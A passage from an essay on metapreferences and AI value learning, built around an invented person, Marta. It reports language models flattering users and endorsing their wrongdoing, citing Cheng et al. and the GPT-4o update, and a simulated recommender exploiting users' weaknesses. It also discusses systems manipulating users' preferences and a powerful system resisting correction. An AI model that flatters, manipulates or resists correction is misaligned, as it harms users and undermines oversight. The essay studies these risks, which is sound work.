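Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes people saved with the limits, because using an app today also increases the desire to use it tomorrow. The estimate depends on a model of how habits build up and on a normative assumption, since they define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. If we instead assumed that people judge how to spend an evening best during the evening itself, the same 48 minutes would count as a justified departure from overcautious plans.

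*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, describes how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of the participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. So we can infer little about any particular person from the average of 48 minutes.

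The brief also estimates that self-control problems cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks. It notes that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit greatly from it. Marta, too, wants to drink less but doesn't necessarily want to give up wine.

People felt slightly better when they used the apps less, as we might expect if their advance choices were a reliable guide to their good. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, but had no statistically significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction. The limits raised the index by 0.04, which could have been chance. In a 2025 study, an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. These periods were short, and the effects may be different now because short videos have become far more common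 since the 2020 experiment. So far, the evidence that many people want to use these apps less is stronger than the evidence that doing so makes them much happier.

### Ranking only what people choose consistently

In 2009 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from choices without deciding in advance which choices are mistakes. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the rule doesn't rank them.

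We can apply this rule to the present-bias model. Suppose a glass gives the drinker 3 on the evening itself and costs her c the next day. On the evening, she drinks if 3 is more than half of c, so whenever c is less than 6. A day ahead both amounts count half, so she chooses wine only if c is less than 3. The rule therefore gives three results:

| Cost the next day | Choice a day ahead | Choice on the evening | Result |
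|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 | Wine | Wine | Wine beats none |
| Between 3 and 6 | None | Wine | Unranked |
| More than 6 | None | None | None beats wine |

The rule ranks wine above no wine for Marta's brother, but it leaves the two evenings unranked for Marta, whose cost is 5. It is still of some use to her, because she would never choose wine with a parking fine over wine without one, but it doesn't settle the question she and her sister care about.

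Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to narrow the gap by excluding some choices, for instance if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If we excluded the choices Marta makes on the evening itself, going without wine would rank higher, and if we excluded those she makes a day ahead, wine would. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences alone can't settle which choices to exclude, because a ranking doesn't record whether a choice came from a value, an addiction or pressure from other people. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to other people's expectations, and the ranking is the same either way. Deciding which choices to exclude requires a judgement from outside the ranking about what is good for people or what is authentic.

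Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists who "purify" preferences by removing errors imagine a rational agent inside people, but have no good account of where this agent's preferences would come from.

Suppose Marta pours wine if the bottle is on the table and makes tea if the kettle is. She knows what both drinks are like, has no false beliefs about them and makes no mistake in reasoning. Her choice might still depend on what is on the table, so there may be no fact about which drink she really prefers. The same problem arises with present bias. Giving more weight to this evening than to tomorrow isn't a mistake in arithmetic, so we need a further reason to favor what Marta preferred the day before.

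The metapreference account can supply one without assuming an inner agent. If Marta minds that the position of a bottle decides how she spends her evenings, that is a real attitude she can express and act on, and her sister can discover it without inventing a rational Marta. But Marta may have no view, or her view may also depend on how the question comes up. In that case it is better to leave the two evenings unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do, than to pretend that purification reveals a ranking.

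### Agreement as a sign of metapreferences

Silva-Leander looks for metapreferences in the choices of groups. His aim is to improve Sen's capability approach, which assesses how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. He wants a standard for weighing different goods that doesn't rely on market prices. He distinguishes self-centred preferences, which vary with people's tastes and circumstances, from metapreferences, which he defines as reasoned preferences that the members of a group share. When someone chooses x over y, he assumes the following:

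1. **Coherence:** neither kind of preference favours y.
2. **Completeness:** at least one of them favours x.
3. **Uncertainty:** each is equally likely to favour x.
4. **Anonymity:** the probability that a self-centred preference favours x is the same for everyone, so nobody counts in advance as more virtuous.
5. **Independence:** different people's self-centred motives are independent of each other.

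Because of the third assumption, we can't tell from a single person's choice which kind of preference produced it. But if many people with different interests agree, their interests are less likely to have coincided by chance. Silva-Leander's axiom of revealed metapreferences therefore states that as a group grows, the probability that its agreed choice comes from a metapreference never falls.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose there is a one-half chance that a shared metapreference favours closing a noisy bar at midnight. Each resident also has an independent one-half chance of having a private interest in closing it, and supports closing it if either motive is present. If one resident supports closing it, the probability that the shared metapreference favours closing is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 67 per cent. The probability rises to 80 per cent if two residents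 both support closing, and to 97 per cent if five all do.

Silva-Leander also uses four further axioms to rank agreements without estimating probabilities. Each person's choice counts equally. A group's agreement carries more weight than that of any smaller group within it. Adding someone who shares both agreements doesn't change which ranks higher. And all groups that fail to agree count the same, whatever their size. He proves that an agreement's weight then depends only on how many people share it. He accepts the awkward consequence that, if political systems are comparable, India's decisions carry more weight than those of almost any other country. For practical use, he suggests that a budget passed by an elected parliament is a better source of weights than market prices, because members of parliament, unlike shoppers, have to reach agreement.

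This may help to find values that people share, but not Marta's interests. Silva-Leander's metapreferences are closer to Bayón's values, since a group has to share them, while nobody else needs to share Marta's wish for her studies to prevail. His first assumption also excludes her case, because if choosing wine means that neither kind of preference favoured abstaining, nobody ever drinks against her own metapreference.

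Agreement can also mislead when the same temptation affects everyone. If five friends all scroll on their phones until two in the morning, their identical choices don't suggest a shared reasoned preference for doing so, because the same apps tempt all five and their motives aren't independent. Silva-Leander requires that the members of the group have equal power and enough information and that no one has coerced or deceived them, but the friends could meet all of these conditions.

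### What people say about their desires

Marta can tell her sister about a metapreference even if she never acts on it, so her words can provide evidence that her evening choices don't. But what she says is also imperfect evidence.

Franklin and colleagues note that people may not report their preferences honestly. One reason is the wish to please. Marta may tell her doctor that she wants to drink less because she expects him to approve. The problem is worse with her sister, who has already made clear what she hopes to hear. Marta might be more candid in an anonymous survey, or with a friend who drinks as much as she does. If she tells the doctor and the friend the same thing, even though they would like different answers, she is more likely to mean it.

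The wording of questions can also affect the answer, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that their order can change people's assessments of their own values. Suppose one interviewer asks Marta about her last hangover and then whether she would like to lose her taste for wine, while another asks about her sister's wedding before asking the same question about wine. She may answer yes to the first interviewer and no to the second, without lying to either. An interviewer can vary the order and see which answers stay the same, but if none do, Marta may have no settled metapreference to report.

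Marta could also be mistaken even when she is alone and sincere. She may believe that it is good to want to drink less and conclude that she wants to have that desire. The two often go together, but someone can admire early risers without wishing to become one. If Marta grew up among people who praised moderation, "I'd like to want less wine" may express only her opinion of moderate people.

To learn which of these Marta means, it would be more useful to ask her about consequences than to find out whether wine is bad for her. She might be right that it is good to want less wine and still not want to want less. If she woke up tomorrow with no taste for wine, would she feel relief or loss? Would she still want the change if nobody found out and she got no credit? If she would be sorry to lose her taste for wine and would want the change only for the praise, her statement was about what is admirable.

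An interviewer also has to choose which comparisons to ask about, because there are far more than anyone could answer. As Edelman and colleagues point out, finding out whether someone values integrity means asking about particular conflicts, such as whether to tell the truth when a lie would be kinder. The interviewer can choose these questions only if he already has some idea of what integrity is. A questionnaire that covered only the taste and price of wine would not reveal that Marta minds giving in to it.

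In theory, asking Marta doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A complete description of her behaviour includes everything she would say and every lock she would buy, and many combinations of goals and errors would fit it. Even the opposite goals, combined with the right errors, could explain why she says she wants to drink less and pays for a lock. So to learn from Marta's words, her sister has to assume that people usually mean what they say unless they have a reason not to. This is a normative assumption, though a modest one that few people would reject.

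With that assumption, her sister can compare kinds of evidence. A wish to please her might explain what Marta tells her, but it doesn't explain well why Marta would buy a lock without telling anyone. Carelessness might explain one purchase, but not a limit that she renews every week for three months. If she also says, however the question comes up, that she would be glad to lose the craving, all of this is hard to explain without a metapreference. If instead she talks about drinking less only when her sister is in the room, and turns down a free lock, saying she enjoys her evenings as they are, her sister should seriously consider that she may be content.

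## Using metapreferences in systems that learn human values

Marta's sister can notice that Marta talks about drinking less only when they are together. A recommender system, the software that selects posts or videos for each user, usually has only records of what Marta clicked on and how long she watched. Chatbot developers also collect approval, such as a thumbs-up on an answer. Clicks and approval are good evidence of what Marta wants at the time but poor evidence of which of her wants she would like to prevail, so a system that learns only from them may keep serving a desire she wishes she didn't have.

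### What clicks and approval leave out

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for a mismatch of this kind on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

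The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the tweets normally varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. When the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

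The mismatch was limited to politics. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement has some value as a signal.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, so that those the user wanted to see came first. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This may be partly because, with only about twenty tweets to choose from, there were few polite ones from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the list became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. But the researchers chose that rule without basing it on anything the users had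 said.

Asking people what they want therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a metapreference. Marta might say she wants to see attacks on a politician she dislikes and also wish she enjoyed them less, but the survey's questions were only about the tweets, so her answers wouldn't include that wish.

Approval can mislead developers in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. Given requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful acts, the models endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the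 wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to endorse or condemn their behaviour. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent better and said they were more likely to use it again. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the messages after a critical reply and in 50 per cent after a flattering one.

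This is good evidence that people can approve of answers that make them worse judges of their own conduct, but no participant received balanced advice. According to an earlier version of the article, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Some participants may therefore have disliked harshness more than they liked flattery.

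The questionnaire also didn't ask participants whether they would want to prefer the flattering chatbot. Many people ask for advice because they want a view that differs from their own, and they would presumably mind learning that the chatbot had only echoed them. The participants may not have noticed the flattery, since they called the two chatbots objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Researchers could find out participants' metapreferences by showing them the chatbots' instructions and then asking which chatbot they would like to consult next time. Cheng and colleagues think that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery.

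OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, a model already in use in its chatbot ChatGPT. After an update on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's answers during training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions.

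In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This was the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help when an answer pleases someone today and embarrasses them next week. But people can be satisfied for a long time with something they wouldn't endorse. If a chatbot agreed with everything Marta said for a year, she might be satisfied throughout, and only an outsider would see that she had stopped listening to her sister.

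### A user with two selves

A company can harm its users in this way even if it wants only to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen, using a model that divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. In the model, only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants.

Suppose Marta opens a video app after studying. The model describes her visit with four quantities:

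- *v* is the average value of a video to her reflective self.
- *W* is the value of what she could do with the time instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that her reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a video makes her impulsive self go straight on to the next one.

While her reflective self is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. Her impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of these costs her W. So the expected length and value of a visit are:

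length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app at all. Here are some results for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8:

| Impulsive pull (p) | Videos per visit | Value to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

The company can observe the middle column but not the right-hand one. As it selects more gripping videos, Marta's visits get longer until she suddenly stops using the app. If the company had instead found videos that held her reflective interest, raising q to 0.9 while p stayed at 0, her visits would have grown to 10 videos and their value to 20. So when visits grow from five videos to nine or ten, Marta may be much better or much worse off.

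Impulsive pull is not always bad. Suppose more gripping videos also tend to be better, so that v rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. A visit is then most valuable, at about 11.5, when p is about 0.55. A company that removed everything gripping would make Marta's evenings slightly worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company use surveys to find out what kind of content it has. After some visits, it would ask users how satisfied they were and compare their answers with the length of the visit. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the videos are probably good but too gripping, and the company could add breaks.

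The model also shows why the company needs to know this first. Suppose that, on average, one item in five is a break that has no value and no pull and leaves Marta's reflective interest almost intact (q = 0.95). If p was 0.9, the breaks shorten her visits from 14 items to about 8.5 and raise their value from 1 to 5.7. If p was 0, the same breaks lower the value from 10 to 8.2.

This procedure works only if Marta answers the survey as her reflective self. The people who talked to the flattering chatbot also answered a survey right after the conversation, and they rated the flattery higher. Asking Marta a week later might help, though by then she may have forgotten which videos she is judging.

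The model also assumes that Marta knows roughly what a visit will be worth to her. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people kept underestimating how much they would use their apps. If Marta does the same, she will keep opening the app after her visits start to leave her worse off, and the company won't see the sudden departure that would have warned it.

Finally, the model assumes that Marta's reflective self is the one to please. She may disagree, because her metapreferences also cover how far to trust calm reflection. A company could let her say which of her judgements should count, but it would then need more data than the lengths of her visits and a satisfaction score.

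### Which changes would the user welcome?

So far Marta's preferences have stayed the same while the company learns about them. But recommendations can also change what people like, and a system that has to predict Marta's choices will do better if she becomes more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, discuss three ways other researchers had tried to prevent this. One is to base recommendations on the preferences a user would have had if she had never used the system. Another is to penalise the system for "unnatural" changes, which are those that random recommendations would not have caused. The third is to stop the algorithm from using a change in the user's preferences as a means to its goal.

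Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes. Suppose a recipe app gives both Marta and her brother a taste for alcohol-free drinks. Marta is delighted, but her brother, who enjoyed wine and came to no harm from it, is annoyed. The app did the same thing to both of them, so a system couldn't distinguish the two cases by what caused the change and would have to know which preferences each of them wanted to have.

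They sort a user's attitudes into four kinds:

| | She likes it | She dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| She approves of her attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She disapproves of her attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Ashton and Franklin distinguish disapproving of a preference from wanting a different one in future, because someone can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. Marta might be embarrassed that she loves a bad soap opera and still hope to love it next year. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because he feels he is missing out.

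In their proposed procedure, the system predicts how a recommendation would change the user's preferences, tells her in advance, and asks whether she is comfortable with the change, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her what it has learned. For example, if it has concluded that she likes musicals from the 1970s, she can say whether this is right. If she says no, the system treats the evidence for that conclusion as an anomaly.

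Predicting how one video will change one person is very difficult, and few people would answer a question before every video. It may be more practical to ask about larger changes, such as when half of Marta's recommendations over a month have been about wine. The question about musicals also needs a second part. Marta could truthfully confirm she likes wine reviews and still wish she didn't, so the system would have to ask both whether she has the taste and whether she wants the system to encourage it.

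Ashton and Franklin are right that a system needs metapreferences to tell which changes are welcome, but a welcome change can still be manipulative. Suppose the recipe app invented a frightening result for Marta's liver test, and she lost her taste for wine, as she had long hoped to. Ashton and Franklin can explain this case, because they also count people's preferences about how their preferences change, and Marta presumably doesn't want anyone to change hers by lying.

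Harder cases arise when a person has no metapreference. Marta, for example, may not care whether she likes jazz. If a company secretly steers her towards jazz because it is cheaper to license, her indifference doesn't make this acceptable. She might object to secret steering in general if asked, but it seems strange that the company should have to ask her to know that it shouldn't steer her secretly. So a defence against manipulation needs some rules of honesty that apply to every user, and metapreferences for cases where honest influence could be welcome to one person and unwelcome to another.

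### Combining one person's preferences

A system that did more than recommend videos would need to know how Marta's preferences fit together. Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that a person's goals can't be inferred from behaviour alone. In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed building a single utility function for a person in stages. The inputs are partial preferences, comparisons a person makes within her own mental models. Marta has one when she pictures tomorrow's practice test with and without a hangover and finds one picture better. Her metapreferences then help determine how much each partial preference counts and which prevails in a conflict. The resulting utility function ranks outcomes that a system could try to achieve.

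Suppose Marta's wish for wine has a strength of 6 and her wish to study a strength of 5. She also has two metapreferences: that studying should count double, which she picked up from her sister, and that anything she wants only because her sister wants it should be ignored. If the system doubles the weight of studying first and then checks only the two wishes for her sister's influence, studying wins by 10 to 6. If it first checks the metapreferences for her sister's influence, it discards the rule about studying, and wine wins by 6 to 5. The result depends on the order of these steps, and Marta may have no view about which order is right.

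A designer then has to choose a default. This problem is manageable, since a reasonable default could settle minor conflicts and a system could ask Marta about the important ones. But the more conflicts the defaults settle, the less the result depends on her.

Gorman and Armstrong also use metapreferences to work out how a person would like her preferences idealised. For instance, she may want to be free of her unconscious prejudices. They think that writing down all the necessary assumptions in advance would be too complex, and expect developers to try some, see what the system does and revise the assumptions. They warn that the system has the wrong goals until this work is finished, and that a powerful system might resist corrections that would stop it from achieving those goals. Developers would therefore have reason to test the procedure on a weak system, such as a study planner that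 can only make suggestions, before they let a system act on the result.

### Asking which value is wiser

Another way to settle conflicts is to ask people which of two values is wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, do this to build a "moral graph". They start with cards, each describing a value a participant expressed. A language model groups values that could be wiser or less wise versions of each other, then writes stories about fictional people who move from one to the other. Participants read a story along with the cards and say whether the person in it became wiser. If a majority agree, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one. Each arrow applies only in a particular context.

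A new value is defined as wiser than an old one if it clarifies what was really important in the old one, or balances it with other important values. Suppose a chatbot is replying to someone who says she wants to drink less. One participant may value respecting her choices, and another may value helping her make choices she will stand by. If most participants think that a person who moves from the first value to the second has understood better why choices matter, the chatbot should follow the second value.

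This resembles a metapreference, because it compares ways of evaluating things instead of the things themselves. It also records a reason for the comparison, which a ranking of rankings doesn't. But the participants judge invented people, and Marta may not share the majority's view. If she thinks that respecting her choices means giving her only the wine recommendations she asked for, a chatbot that follows the graph will go against her view. The result is closer to what Bayón calls values than to what he calls interests, and it is better suited to setting a chatbot's general policy than to advising one person about her evenings.

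The stories are a weak point because the language model is instructed to make each move seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a skilful story might persuade participants in either direction. A developer could check this by also generating a story for the reverse move and showing it to other participants. If majorities approve of both moves, the votes measure how well the stories are written.

Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of participants rank the values, from most to least wise, as honesty, kindness, loyalty; a third rank them as kindness, loyalty, honesty; and a third rank them as loyalty, honesty, kindness. Two thirds then think honesty is wiser than kindness, two thirds think kindness is wiser than loyalty, and two thirds think loyalty is wiser than honesty. Every value loses to another by majority vote, although each participant's ranking is consistent.

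After taking part, 70.3 per cent of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent had gained respect for the other participants. These results are encouraging for a method of public discussion, though people can learn from and respect each other without reaching wise conclusions.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman et al., December 2025) takes the idea further. It argues that both AI systems and institutions such as markets need "thick models of value", which represent what a person values with enough structure to distinguish lasting values from passing impulses or social pressure. A thick model of Marta's wish to study might record that she wants an independent life. If the city abolished the taxi exam, a system using that model could help her look for another route to independence, which a list of her rankings would give it no reason to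 do. But someone must decide what structure to look for, and a system designed to find a deeper value behind every wish may infer one when Marta just likes wine.

### What a system could do with the knowledge

Marta would have to tell a system a good deal about herself before it could serve her metapreferences. If she says, "I want to study, but I can't resist a cliffhanger," she reveals both her goal and the easiest way to distract her from it. Gorman and Armstrong simulated the risk with a system that recommends one video a day out of a thousand, and whose only goal is that the user watches it to the end. Let *a* be the squared distance between a video and the user's preferences, and *b* the squared distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. In the simulation, these determine how likely she is to finish the video and how much she gains from it:

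chance of finishing = e^(−a − b)

value to the user = 10 − 100a

A value below zero means that she would have been better off doing something else. Here is how the formulas apply to two invented videos:

| Video | a | b | Chance that Marta finishes | Value to Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good film about her city | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | +5 |
| A thriller full of cliffhangers | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

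The system recommends the thriller. Averaged over 150 simulated users, a system that knew everything about them got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos but left them worse off by about 2.4 a day. A system that always chose the video the user would prefer got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but they gained about 3 a day.

Gorman and Armstrong also compared a system that started with information only about users' preferences with one that started with information only about their weaknesses. The two were equally successful at getting people to finish videos, but the one that started with preferences did less harm. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it's better for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and infer their values from their behavior. This counts against methods such as the two-self model, in which a company has to estimate how easily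 its videos hold a user against her will.

The simulation more strongly supports a slightly different conclusion, which is that before Marta reveals her metapreferences, she should care more about what the company rewards the system for than about exactly which facts it has. The system that began with preferences also learned users' weaknesses by watching what they finished, and its results drifted towards −2.4. Its head start was temporary because its goal was still to get people to finish videos, while the system that benefited its users had a different goal.

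She can also get some help without revealing much. A phone lock that closes the video app at ten o'clock needs only the time she chose. If a separate program enforces the lock and sends nothing to the video company, the company doesn't learn that she has trouble stopping. A chatbot that remembers her personal history is riskier, since OpenAI reported that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

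A system could also change the metapreferences it is supposed to follow. Suppose Marta now rates a sober year at 8 and a year of contented drinking at 3. If a system persuaded her to stop caring about her exam, she would rate the sober year at 4 and the year of drinking at 9. A system that aims for the highest rating at the end of the year will try to persuade her, because it can then get a 9 instead of an 8. If it has to use her ratings from the start of the year, it has no reason to persuade her, but it will also ignore any better view she reaches on her own.

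Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that this problem is general. They compared eight ways of defining what it means to serve a person whose preferences can change, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. For example, a system that may do only what Marta's present and future selves would all approve of could hardly help her choose a career.

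Ashton and Franklin accept that a system could get round their proposal by changing a user's metapreferences first, but they add that metapreferences tend to be more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it may take something like a chronic illness to change her wish to be healthy. Manipulation is therefore harder but still possible, especially for a chatbot that someone consults every day for years.

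A partial remedy is to record Marta's metapreferences where the system can't influence them, such as in a conversation with her sister before she starts using it, and compare them with what she says later. If they differ, there is reason to ask her what changed her mind, since she may have learned something or been manipulated. It would be worrying if her only answer were that the chatbot agreed with her.

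### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think these proposals improve the wrong thing. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that an AI system shouldn't simply follow a person's instructions, choices or informed preferences, because people can want things that harm others. He thought developers should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair.

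This objection also applies to metapreferences. Suppose Marta's brother has a grudge against a neighbour and wants his wish for revenge to prevail over his wish for a quiet life. He has thought about it calmly and would be ashamed to let the grudge go. A chatbot that served his metapreferences would help him take revenge. Bayón's account can at least describe why this is wrong, because it separates moral reasons from a person's interests. But then the limits on what the chatbot may do for him must come from something other than his preferences.

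In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Franklin and Ashton, went further. They doubt that preferences adequately represent what people value, and propose that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by the people affected. A tutoring program for Marta's exam, for example, should explain her mistakes, tell her when it lacks information about a street and stop the practice once she has mastered the material. Teachers and students could largely agree on these standards without knowing how Marta ranks studying, wine and company.

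This is a more practical target for many products, and it avoids collecting the sensitive information that worries Gorman and Armstrong. But a good tutor also has to know what a student wants to achieve. If Marta asks for ten more minutes of jokes when she had planned to revise, the tutor's role alone doesn't settle whether to remind her of the plan, because that depends on whether she wants reminders. Metapreferences help the system decide what to do for her, within any limits that the standards for its role set for everyone.

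Anthropic combines the two in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company tells the models not to encourage excessive reliance, and considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. OpenAI's rules for its own models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its flattering update.

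A written rule therefore isn't enough. OpenAI said it had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, and it has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user feedback looks good. A rule about reflective endorsement is harder to test than a rule against flattery, because the right answer differs between users. Marta may want to learn her street names by heart, while a driver who already has his licence may be happy to let a chatbot plan every route. A developer could show a sample of users the transcript of a conversation some weeks later and ask whether the help they got was the help they would want to want. Ideally, the developer would ask Marta when she is neither tired nor trying to please anyone.
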